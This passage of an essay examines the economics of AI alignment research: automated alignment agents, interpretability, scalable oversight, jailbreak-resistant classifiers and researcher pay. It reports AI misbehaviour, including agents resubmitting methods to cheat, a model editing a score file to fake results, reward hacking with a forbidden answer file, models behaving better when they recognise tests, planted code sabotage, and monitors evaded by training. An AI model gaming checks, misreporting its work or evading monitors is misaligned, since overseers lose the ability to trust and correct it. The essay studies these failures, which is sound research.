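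The agents tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each fault at once. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again. They could continue for up to 48 hours, and they shared their results with one another. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using test data, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

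Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For a benchmark $b$ with a maximum score of 1, the measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7 closes 25% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when progress is uneven. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks scores about 25%, while one that closes 60%, 60% and 0% scores zero.

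For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

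Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The people got one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Researchers at leading companies might also have had better ideas. But the agents were much cheaper. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for its experiments, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea.

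In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the same ten faults.

If results like these hold up, a company could multiply its alignment research without hiring anyone, and chips would become the limit. The 150 or so methods for one fault took about 75 chip-hours of training, which is very little. But other faults may appear only when an agent works for days. If one experiment needed 64 chips for two days, 150 experiments would take about 460,000 chip-hours. Safety researchers would then be asking for computing power, which OpenAI refused the Superalignment team. Chen and colleagues worry that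 alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

Automation also favours work on faults that researchers can already measure. Customers notice many of the ten faults, such as hallucination and privacy violations, but the agents also made progress on power-seeking, which customers don't notice. The agents depend more on having a benchmark than on commercial demand. When a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark, they have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts because the agents had cheated, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

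Cheating of that kind is fairly easy to catch, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, is about mistakes that nobody catches. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people can't reliably check. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could therefore produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with an error that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Scalable oversight is one of the fields with this problem, so it would still need experienced people after progress on sycophancy and jailbreaks had come to depend mostly on buying chips.

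## Interpretability, scalable oversight and robustness: whether they pay and who funds them

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company had invested early in interpretability although the research had little or no commercial value. In February 2026 investors valued Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, at $1.25 billion. Scalable oversight and robustness also have commercial uses, but in all three fields companies pay for only part of the work needed for safety.

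### Finding concepts inside a model

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes the goal of interpretability as a check, like an MRI scan, that would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie, seeks power or has weak safeguards. Questioning the model isn't enough, because a deceptive model could give reassuring answers.

Such a scan is hard to build because developers don't design a model's inner workings, which emerge during training as billions of numbers. Most artificial neurons in a language model also respond to several unrelated concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains this with an example of three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. Since 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs, a model can represent far more concepts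 than it has neurons.

To untangle these combinations, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. It takes the activity $h$ at some point in the model and rewrites it as a long list of numbers $f$, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. Training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

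$$\|h - \hat{h}(f)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

Here $\hat{h}(f)$ is the rebuilt activity, so the first term penalises errors in rebuilding it. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many entries of the list at once. If the method works, each entry corresponds to something a person can name, which researchers call a feature.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had another AI system label them. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3%.

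Later results were disappointing. Different teams mapping the same model got different features, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that detectors built from features would work better on unfamiliar text, but this was mostly wrong. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that the method is good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the field's investment in it.

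### Two audits

The best-known practical success used a much simpler method. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model misbehaved in none of the company's existing alignment tests. It had become much better at recognising tests, and it did not misbehave when it recognised one.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and took the difference, $v$, as a rough direction for "this is a test". They then subtracted some multiple of it while the model took the tests again:

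$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the change only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, or lower, because altering a model's activity may itself cause misbehaviour. Without the change, however, the audit would have reported 0%, which was clearly too low. Google DeepMind gives no indication that the finding delayed the release.

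In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a more ambitious tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Researchers can use these patterns to list the words that are active inside the model, even if it never writes them.

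The researchers tested whether these patterns affect Claude's answers by replacing one with another. They asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the pattern helped determine the answer.

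Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file instead, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false values. Anyone who read the edit could have seen that the values were false, so reading the model's internal patterns mainly helped to rule out an honest mistake. The method was more useful on a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code. That model's answers to ordinary requests looked unremarkable, but patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of them. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the fault themselves.

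The tool also misses ideas that don't correspond to a single word or word fragment, and Anthropic doesn't know what determines which patterns become active. The tool is evidence that an auditor can catch some hidden misbehaviour, but it doesn't yet justify concluding that a model has none.

### What Goodfire's customers want

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025 (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). Amodei called interpretability one of the best bets for making AI understandable and steerable (Verdict, *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*). Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 from investors including Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. OpenAI has since discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, according to The Information's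 *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two lines of business. One is changing how models behave, and the company says it halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability in training. The other is extracting scientific knowledge from models trained on data that people find hard to read. Goodfire studied a model built by Prima Mente, a biology company, and says it identified a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. Its other partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. These are Goodfire's own claims, made in a funding announcement that gives no revenue figures, so the valuation reflects investors' hopes rather than sales.

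Anthropic also saw a market for interpretability. Amodei pointed out that the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability. In the staffing model above, this moves part of interpretability from $y$, the work without a product payoff, to $x$. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is a small piece of evidence for crowding in, because a company that sells chatbots funded interpretability research at another company. It may have done so out of conviction rather than because of any profit from RLHF.

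A customer can ask Goodfire for fewer hallucinations because hallucination is a known fault that can be measured. Amodei's scan also has to find problems that nobody has described yet. In his essay, Amodei gave Anthropic's target as interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he gave the full scan five to ten years, which would mean 2030 to 2035. No company advertises for someone to prove that a model has no hidden goal, and no customer could easily tell whether the proof was sound.

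### The turn to nearer uses

By late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped treating the complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. The team now starts from a problem that matters for making very capable AI safe, then chooses a task on today's models that would show progress on it. It also tries simple methods before complicated ones. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for the change using the audit of Sonnet 4.5, in which a direction taken from a single pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders.

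*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers will now keep whatever beats a simple method on some measure, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts much the same, since the team would be rewarding the part of its work that it can measure. Google DeepMind acknowledges some of this risk, giving the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, which would score perfectly on a test but miss strategic deception.

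This is a documented case of practical research displacing impractical research inside an AI company. The team's stated reasons, which differ from those in the complaint about RLHF, are disappointing results and a fair chance of very powerful AI within two to five years. A team at a large company might not disclose a commercial motive if it had one. But the example it recommends, stopping a model from behaving better in tests than in use, makes the model look worse before a launch, so it would be an odd choice for a team trying to increase sales.

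### Why interpretability is popular

Interpretability makes up about a quarter of the companies' safety papers in Delaney and colleagues' count, more than its product value before 2025 would suggest. Some critics suspect companies favour it because understanding a model can help developers make it more powerful. They add that the field has shaped how engineers think about language models. That influence would speed up capabilities research without leaving evidence in any particular product.

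Others in the field reply that nobody has identified a major capability advance that depended on interpretability, and that RLHF was a far better commercial bet. They think interpretability is popular because it is pleasant to work on. A newcomer can pick a small open model, look for one mechanism in it and find out fairly soon whether the idea was right. Amodei made a similar point when he encouraged academics to join because much of the work doesn't need a huge computing budget. Most problems in aligning very capable systems are vaguer, and researchers can work on them for years without knowing whether they are making progress.

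The timing favours the second explanation. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Goodfire only started in 2024, so much of that growth came before interpretability had notable customers. A research manager looking for capability gains would also have had little reason to put most of a year into sparse autoencoders, because nobody had established their practical value.

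However, quick feedback explains the popularity of autoencoder research better than its progress. Google DeepMind's team could immediately measure how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activity, but it did not know how accurate it needed to be, and the measure may not have mattered. The team thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether the method would achieve what it wanted.

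The suspicion about capabilities will be harder to dismiss now that companies have begun to use interpretability in training. Interpretability skills also transfer easily to ordinary machine-learning jobs, which may attract people whatever the field's effect on capabilities. But if tractability was the main cause of the field's growth up to 2025, holding back profitable research would not have moved those people to the vague problems. Somebody would have had to make the vague problems easier to work on, or pay people to work on them anyway.

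### Judges who know less than the model

That vagueness is a bigger problem for scalable oversight than for most fields. Oversight methods have to work even when the supervised AI would gain from a wrong judgement.

Supporters of debate between two AI systems hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so that the honest side tends to win. A model-written critique needs only one extra model, which lists possible faults in an answer for the judge to check. Someone who would never have found a bug on line 640 of a program may still be able to confirm it once it is pointed out.

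Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about long passages from QuALITY, one of the collections that Ren and colleagues examined. Two debaters who could read the passage, one of them always defending a wrong answer, argued before a judge who could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. It helped that the passage settled every question and that the debaters could quote from it, but no such text exists for judging whether the next model is safe.

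*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

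That last result shows why a company would pay for this research. Customers also want legal analysis and long research reports, where verifiable rewards don't work. To train a model on these tasks, a developer needs a grader, and improving the grader improves the product. This part of scalable oversight is post-training, so AI companies can pay for it out of their product budgets.

They have less reason to check whether a model is misleading the grader. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are good, 69.3% contain ordinary mistakes, and 0.7% are wrong in a way that happens to mislead the grader. The grader accepts 90% of the good answers, 90% of the misleading ones and only 5% of the ordinary mistakes. Suppose also that each round of training makes a kind of answer more common in proportion to how often the grader accepts it. If $s_i$ is the share of one kind of answer and $a_i$ its acceptance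 rate, its share after a round is

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i a_i}{\sum_j s_j a_j}.$$

| | Good answers | Ordinary mistakes | Misleading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 69.3% | 0.7% |
| After one round | 86.8% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| After two rounds | 97.0% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| After three rounds | 97.7% | 0.04% | 2.3% |

The company would consider this a great success. The grader now accepts 90% of the model's answers, up from 31%, and almost all of those are good. Nearly all the remaining errors are ones the grader tends to miss, so using it again won't find them. Removing those errors would improve the product by at most 2.3 percentage points. If a few of them are deliberate faults in code that other people's safety depends on, society would gain much more than the company from removing them.

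The example assumes that the grader scores misleading answers exactly as high as good ones. If it scored them higher, they would gradually replace the good ones and customers would complain. Something similar happened with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, and this has created a market for tools that detect it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating. The company built probes, small detectors trained on a model's internal activity, that pick up the signal in real time.

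In November 2026 Goodfire went a step further and used probes in training. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment in which models solved mathematical puzzles with a file of answers at hand that they had been told not to open. Under ordinary training they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire's technique penalises a model when a probe detects the cheating. In simplified form, the reward becomes

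$$R = c - \lambda m,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $m$ is the probe's reading and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, but it has tested the technique only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones.

Under this formula, a model gets the same reward whether it lowers $m$ by not cheating or by cheating in a way that the probe doesn't register. A company that trains against its best detector may therefore end up with one that no longer detects cheating. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes a dispute over whether such training spoils interpretability as an independent check. As a precaution, the company could use some probes only for audits, but those probes would bring in no revenue.

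The harder part of scalable oversight is showing that a judge is right when nobody knows the answer and the model may be trying to mislead. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked towards this, and automated alignment research would make the problem more urgent.

### A safeguard and its price

Robustness has the most convincing product of the three fields. In 2025 Anthropic introduced classifiers that monitor conversations with Claude and block answers that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of conversations it refused by 0.38 percentage points. The added cost is high for a feature that hardly any customer will knowingly use.

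In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), interpretability research paid for itself by making the safeguard much cheaper to run. A probe screens every conversation, and a separate model examines only the roughly 5.5% that look suspicious. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activity that the main model has already computed. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per word fragment than even a small separate model.

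The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Running cost compared with the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
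| One large classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old safeguard's cost, not the model's. If the previous generation cost about as much as the 2025 version, the new safeguard would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new safeguard would have refused one request in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals may be lower.

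The evidence that the new version is also safer is weaker. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. But if the new version were as vulnerable as the previous generation, the expected number of successes in that many attempts would be only 3.7, and a result of one or none would still occur about 12% of the time. The tests of the two generations also used different questions and rewards for testers. With a lot of effort, experts outside the paid programme eventually found attacks on the two-classifier version that worked on every question. It is fair to conclude that Anthropic cut the cost enormously without any sign of losing protection.

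Anthropic paid for this work on building safety into a product, and government institutes in Britain and the United States helped test versions of the system. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI complaining that it put products ahead of safety, was one of the senior people who guided the work.

Companies have further reasons to protect agents from hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page or email. If a customer's agent sends money to a stranger, the customer will know to blame the company. Interpretability may also help, since patterns for "injection" and "fake" became active in Claude when it read search results containing hidden attempts to manipulate it. In both cases the attacker is an outsider, and the company can pay people to imitate the attack and show the measured results to regulators and customers.

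### Failures without an attacker

A model can also fail badly when nobody is attacking it, as when agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. A safeguard that screens for information about weapons would not detect an agent quietly weakening a security check, because the agent writes nothing about weapons.

Testing for such failures is also harder to finish. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly

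$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

A company would need about three million tests without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks. If each test took an hour, at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid to run an agent, the tests would cost $12 million. A large AI company could afford that for a few kinds of task, but the money would be wasted if the model could tell the tests from real work. The Sonnet 4.5 audit showed how inaccurate the results can be, and in that case the researchers already suspected what was wrong.

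Customers also want protection from these failures, but they can't tell which companies provide it. Two companies may both report no failures when just one of them has checked whether its model behaved well only because it was being tested. An insurer or regulator could ask for stronger evidence, but would first need a test that a model can't recognise as a test, and researchers are still trying to build one.

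### What still has no buyer

| Field | Product use by 2026 | Who pays | What lacks a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Cheap monitoring, fewer hallucinations, findings from scientific models | AI companies, Goodfire's investors and customers, grant-makers | A scan that finds problems nobody has thought to look for |
| Scalable oversight | Critiques and graders for training on work that programs can't check | AI companies through post-training, grant-makers | Evidence that a judge is right when the model may be misleading it |
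| Robustness | Protection against misuse and hijacked agents | AI companies, with governments helping to test | Assurance about rare failures that no attacker causes |

Interpretability, scalable oversight and robustness are no longer severely underfunded as a whole, but companies still have too little reason to find out how a model behaves when it could mislead the people checking it. This is because buyers can't recognise good work of this kind, and much of the harm from neglecting it would fall on people who aren't customers. How much more society should spend is less clear, because some of this work lacks promising methods as well as money. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the funding to keep trying to reverse-engineer models completely, but chose not to.

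If profitable work is drawing researchers away from the research in the last column of the table, it is probably work in the same field, under the same name, rather than RLHF. The people best able to look for hidden goals can also build probes for hallucinations, and the people best able to study models that mislead can also build graders for legal analysis. A funder who supports "interpretability" or "robustness" without specifying which kind of work could easily end up paying for something that a company would have bought anyway.

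## Pay and careers of alignment researchers

Companies often want to hire the same people for product work who could search a model for hidden goals, so profitable research could displace other research by drawing away its staff. If post-training teams need more staff and few people can do the work, companies raise their offers. A university or non-profit laboratory with a fixed budget can then either match those offers and employ fewer people or lose researchers to companies, so interpretability research could shrink even if no one cut its budget.

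High pay in AI can crowd out other safety research only if researchers are scarce, are willing to move for money, and change what they work on when they move.

### What universities and companies pay

The most reliable pay figures come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched published papers to US Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Employers report the earnings, so they don't depend on who chose to answer a survey. The table gives annual pay in 2015 dollars.

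| AI researchers | Universities | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Men, average, 2001–2010 | $99,000 | $120,000 |
| Men, average, 2011–2021 | $93,000 | $158,000 |
| Women, average, 2001–2010 | $79,000 | $88,000 |
| Women, average, 2011–2021 | $77,000 | $113,000 |
| Top 1%, 2001 | $301,000 | $595,000 |
| Top 1%, 2021 | $392,000 | $1.94 million |

The pay gap at the top grew about fivefold, compared with 75% among scientists in all fields. The industry figures include shares that employees own and options they have exercised, but not later gains on those shares, so they probably understate what the best-paid people receive. Some of the fall in university pay comes from a growing number of PhD students and part-time teachers in the data.

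Top industry pay began rising sharply in the early 2010s, around the time a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. OpenAI didn't offer customers a model trained on human feedback until 2021, so RLHF can't have opened the pay gap between companies and universities, though it may have widened it since. The records also don't separate alignment researchers from everyone else in AI, so they don't show whether a company now offers more for post-training than for interpretability. That difference matters more to the crowding-out claim than the gap with universities.

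Newcomers earn far less. MATS, a 12-week fellowship in AI safety research, offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend plus housing and $12,000 worth of computing. The stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, close to the US National Institutes of Health's base pay of $61,008 for a new postdoctoral researcher, as reported by The Transmitter.

### Four years at a non-profit

Shares make a company's offer harder to value than a salary alone. In a hypothetical case, a non-profit laboratory offers a researcher $150,000 a year, and a company offers her $300,000 a year plus shares worth $600,000 on the day she joins. A quarter of the shares vest, or become hers to keep, at the end of each year.

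| Share price before the first shares vest | Company, four years | Non-profit, four years | What she gives up at the non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | $1.2 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Stays the same | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Triples | $3.0 million | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |

These sums ignore tax and the difficulty of selling shares in a private company.

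Suppose she joins the company, its share price triples, and after two years she wants to leave for the non-profit. The half of her shares that hasn't vested is now worth $900,000. She would also lose $300,000 in salary over the remaining two years. Leaving halfway would cost her $1.2 million, as much as turning down the whole offer would have cost at the original share price.

A researcher who moves from post-training to the interpretability team at the same company normally keeps her shares, so shares tie people to a company much more than to RLHF. They also give her a personal stake in the company's sales, which could affect her view of what is worth studying.

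### Less pay for more science

Some people would still choose the non-profit. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested whether scientists accept lower pay for jobs that let them do more science. Comparing salaries across people gives a misleading answer, because the ablest scientists tend to get both the best pay and the most freedom. Stern avoided this by using postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers, and comparing the offers each person got. In simplified form, the relationship is

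$$w_{ij} = a_i + b\,S_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the pay employer $j$ offers scientist $i$, $a_i$ is the pay that scientist can command anywhere, $S_{ij}$ is how much science the job allows, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else. If scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom, $b$ is negative.

To see why $a_i$ matters, imagine a strong candidate with offers of $100,000 for a job with research freedom and $110,000 for one without. A weaker candidate has offers of $80,000 and $88,000. If the strong candidate takes the job with freedom and the weaker one takes the job without it, freedom seems to come with $12,000 more in pay, even though each candidate was offered 10% more to give it up.

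Stern found that $b$ was negative, even among offers from employers outside universities. The result depended on including $a_i$. Applied to alignment, this means universities and non-profits don't have to match a company's pay in full if they offer more freedom.

A company that lets its safety researchers publish can probably hire them for less. So if a safety team is paid less than a post-training team, that doesn't prove the company values safety less. People might just enjoy the safety work more.

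It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. Someone who accepts 10% less pay for freedom may not accept 80% less, roughly the gap between the top 1% in universities and the top 1% in industry in 2021. But Stern's biologists were giving up money to do science, and some alignment researchers would presumably give up more for a chance to prevent a disaster.

### When there aren't enough researchers

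In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) studied what happens when research money grows faster than the supply of researchers. Most research spending goes on salaries. If the number of scientists changes little, extra money mostly raises their pay, and the amount of research grows less than the spending.

Goolsbee found in US wage data that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was related to defence. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers saw no such gains. This makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30–50% too high. Companies that got no government money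 also had to pay more for scientists, so the spending directly crowded out some private research.

In the alignment case the roles are reversed, with companies raising pay and non-profits having to meet it. How much this hurts non-profits depends on how many new people higher pay attracts. Suppose the number of researchers is

$$L = k w^{\varepsilon},$$

where $w$ is pay, $k$ sets the size of the field, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly numbers respond to pay. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a 1% rise in pay brings in about 0.5% more researchers. Total spending on pay is $wL$, so multiplying it by $m$ multiplies pay by $m^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$.

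In a hypothetical field, companies employ 90 researchers and non-profits employ 10, all at the same pay. If companies double their spending on researchers while the non-profits' budget stays fixed, total spending rises by a factor of 1.9.

| $\varepsilon$ | Rise in pay | Researchers at companies | Researchers at non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody new enters) | 90% | 94.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 117.3 | 6.5 |
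| 2 | 24% | 145.3 | 8.1 |
| Unlimited supply | 0% | 180 | 10 |

Non-profits lose researchers whenever supply is limited, even if the field as a whole grows a lot. But the kind of work those researchers did doesn't necessarily shrink. When $\varepsilon$ is 2, companies gain 55 researchers and non-profits lose two, so the amount of that work stays the same if just two of the 55 do it. When nobody new enters the field, every researcher the companies gain would have to do that work to keep the amount the same.

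Stern's finding offers non-profits only limited help when company pay rises. If people accept 20% less to work at a non-profit, it can employ 25% more of them on the same budget. But if they always want 80% of what companies pay, a rise in company pay cuts the number it can employ by the same percentage as if they wanted full company pay. Non-profits are protected from such rises only if they employ people who don't mind how far the pay gap widens.

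### How scarce they are

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argues that paying for more research may achieve little if universities don't train more scientists. AI seems to have avoided the worst of this problem. In the census data, the number of AI researchers in US industry rose from about 7,500 in 2001–2010 to 18,000 in 2011–2021, while average pay rose by around 30% for both men and women. Many of the new researchers were born abroad, particularly in China and India. Some of the new researchers would have entered the field without the higher pay, so $\varepsilon$ can't be calculated from these figures. Top pay more than tripled over the two decades, which suggests that the shortage was mainly of researchers at the very top.

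Many people want to do safety research. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. It used an AI system to screen out applicants who clearly fell short, and about 600 of the rest reached the final stage, in which mentors ranked them. The programme has roughly 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so it depends heavily on experienced researchers, whom beginners can't replace.

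When a company hires a mentor, the field could therefore lose several future researchers as well as the mentor's own work. But many company employees continue to teach. MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with one of the programme's directors, mentions Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Arthur Conmy of DeepMind. In such cases, company salaries help fund the training of people who may work elsewhere.

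### Where people go

Census records are the best evidence of how often researchers actually move to industry. The share of AI researchers at US universities who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among those under 40, the annual rate rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left for industry with people of the same age and field who moved to another university, which partly controls for differences between people who change jobs and people who stay. Those who left for industry earned 63% more. Three years later, they were publishing 64% fewer papers and obtaining more than six times as many patents. Among scientists in all fields, the corresponding gain in earnings was 23%.

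Moves to companies took people out of open research, but most of these moves had nothing to do with RLHF. After 2017, young researchers moved more often to companies that were over 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, while moves to all other companies stayed flat. OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to be in the first group, although a subsidiary of a large company, such as DeepMind, could be.

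Publication records cover more countries but miss people who stop publishing. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked 60,701 AI researchers through their papers and found that 8% had moved from universities to industry. The true share is probably higher, because people who move to industry publish much less. Those who moved were cited more at first, but the gain faded the longer they stayed in industry. A later study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited academics from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential.

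Information about safety researchers' careers comes mostly from surveys by the programmes that trained them. MATS says about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. In 2025 it counted more than 200 alumni at a list of employers that included AI companies, non-profits such as METR, and a British government institute, so the figure doesn't show what share work at AI companies. A 2025 alumni survey doesn't show this clearly either. In one group of fellows, 94% supposedly worked at a safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap. The 123 respondents also chose to take part, and people who have left the field have less reason to respond.

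Even a perfect survey of this kind could miss crowding out within safety research, because a graduate who gave up interpretability to work on RLHF would still be counted in the 80%.

Only a few moves from safety to capabilities are on record. In a 2024 survey, three alumni of the programme said they were working on AI capabilities. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work, and the third was at a start-up incubator with a safety focus. Pretraining comes before RLHF, so even these cases show people moving towards building models in general. OpenAI's split of its alignment team around 2020 is a better example of people moving to product-related alignment work. Jan Leike, however, resigned from OpenAI and went on to guide safety research at Anthropic, so a safety researcher who leaves one company can continue that work at another.

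### What else attracts them

Pay may not be the main reason to join a company. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021) also cite data and computing power, which companies have in quantities few universities can afford. Access to the models themselves also attracts interpretability researchers. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, required access to the model's internals. A non-profit that matched Anthropic's salaries would still have lost anyone who wanted to do that work.

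This makes pay a less likely explanation for displacement, but it doesn't make displacement itself less likely. If researchers move to get access to leading models, companies can draw them away from universities without outbidding them. Those who move give up research that doesn't need such models, including much of the theory behind alignment, for which there was already little demand.

People who move to industry publish less, so wanting to publish is usually a reason to stay out of it. Status can favour either choice, because a famous employer and a well-cited paper both help a career. In the alumni survey, 30 people said the fellowship had helped them by strengthening their CV, almost as many as the 32 who mentioned better research skills. Early in a career, work with a clear result is the easiest to show a future employer, which favours anything with a benchmark.

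Some researchers have avoided the choice by holding a university post and a company job at once, which let them teach and train students while using a company's resources. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some professors see no change in how common these arrangements are, while one at New York University says competition for talent has made them rarer. The census records suggest that they became more common up to 2021, as AI academics earned a rising share of their income from second jobs. If joint posts have since become harder to get, company hiring now takes more away from universities.

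### Choosing research from inside a company

In the optimistic view, high pay brings people into the field who would otherwise have gone into finance or ordinary software. It also makes alignment a less risky choice for students, who know that their skills will lead to a well-paid job if years of research don't work out. This helps unprofitable research as long as some of those students stay with it.

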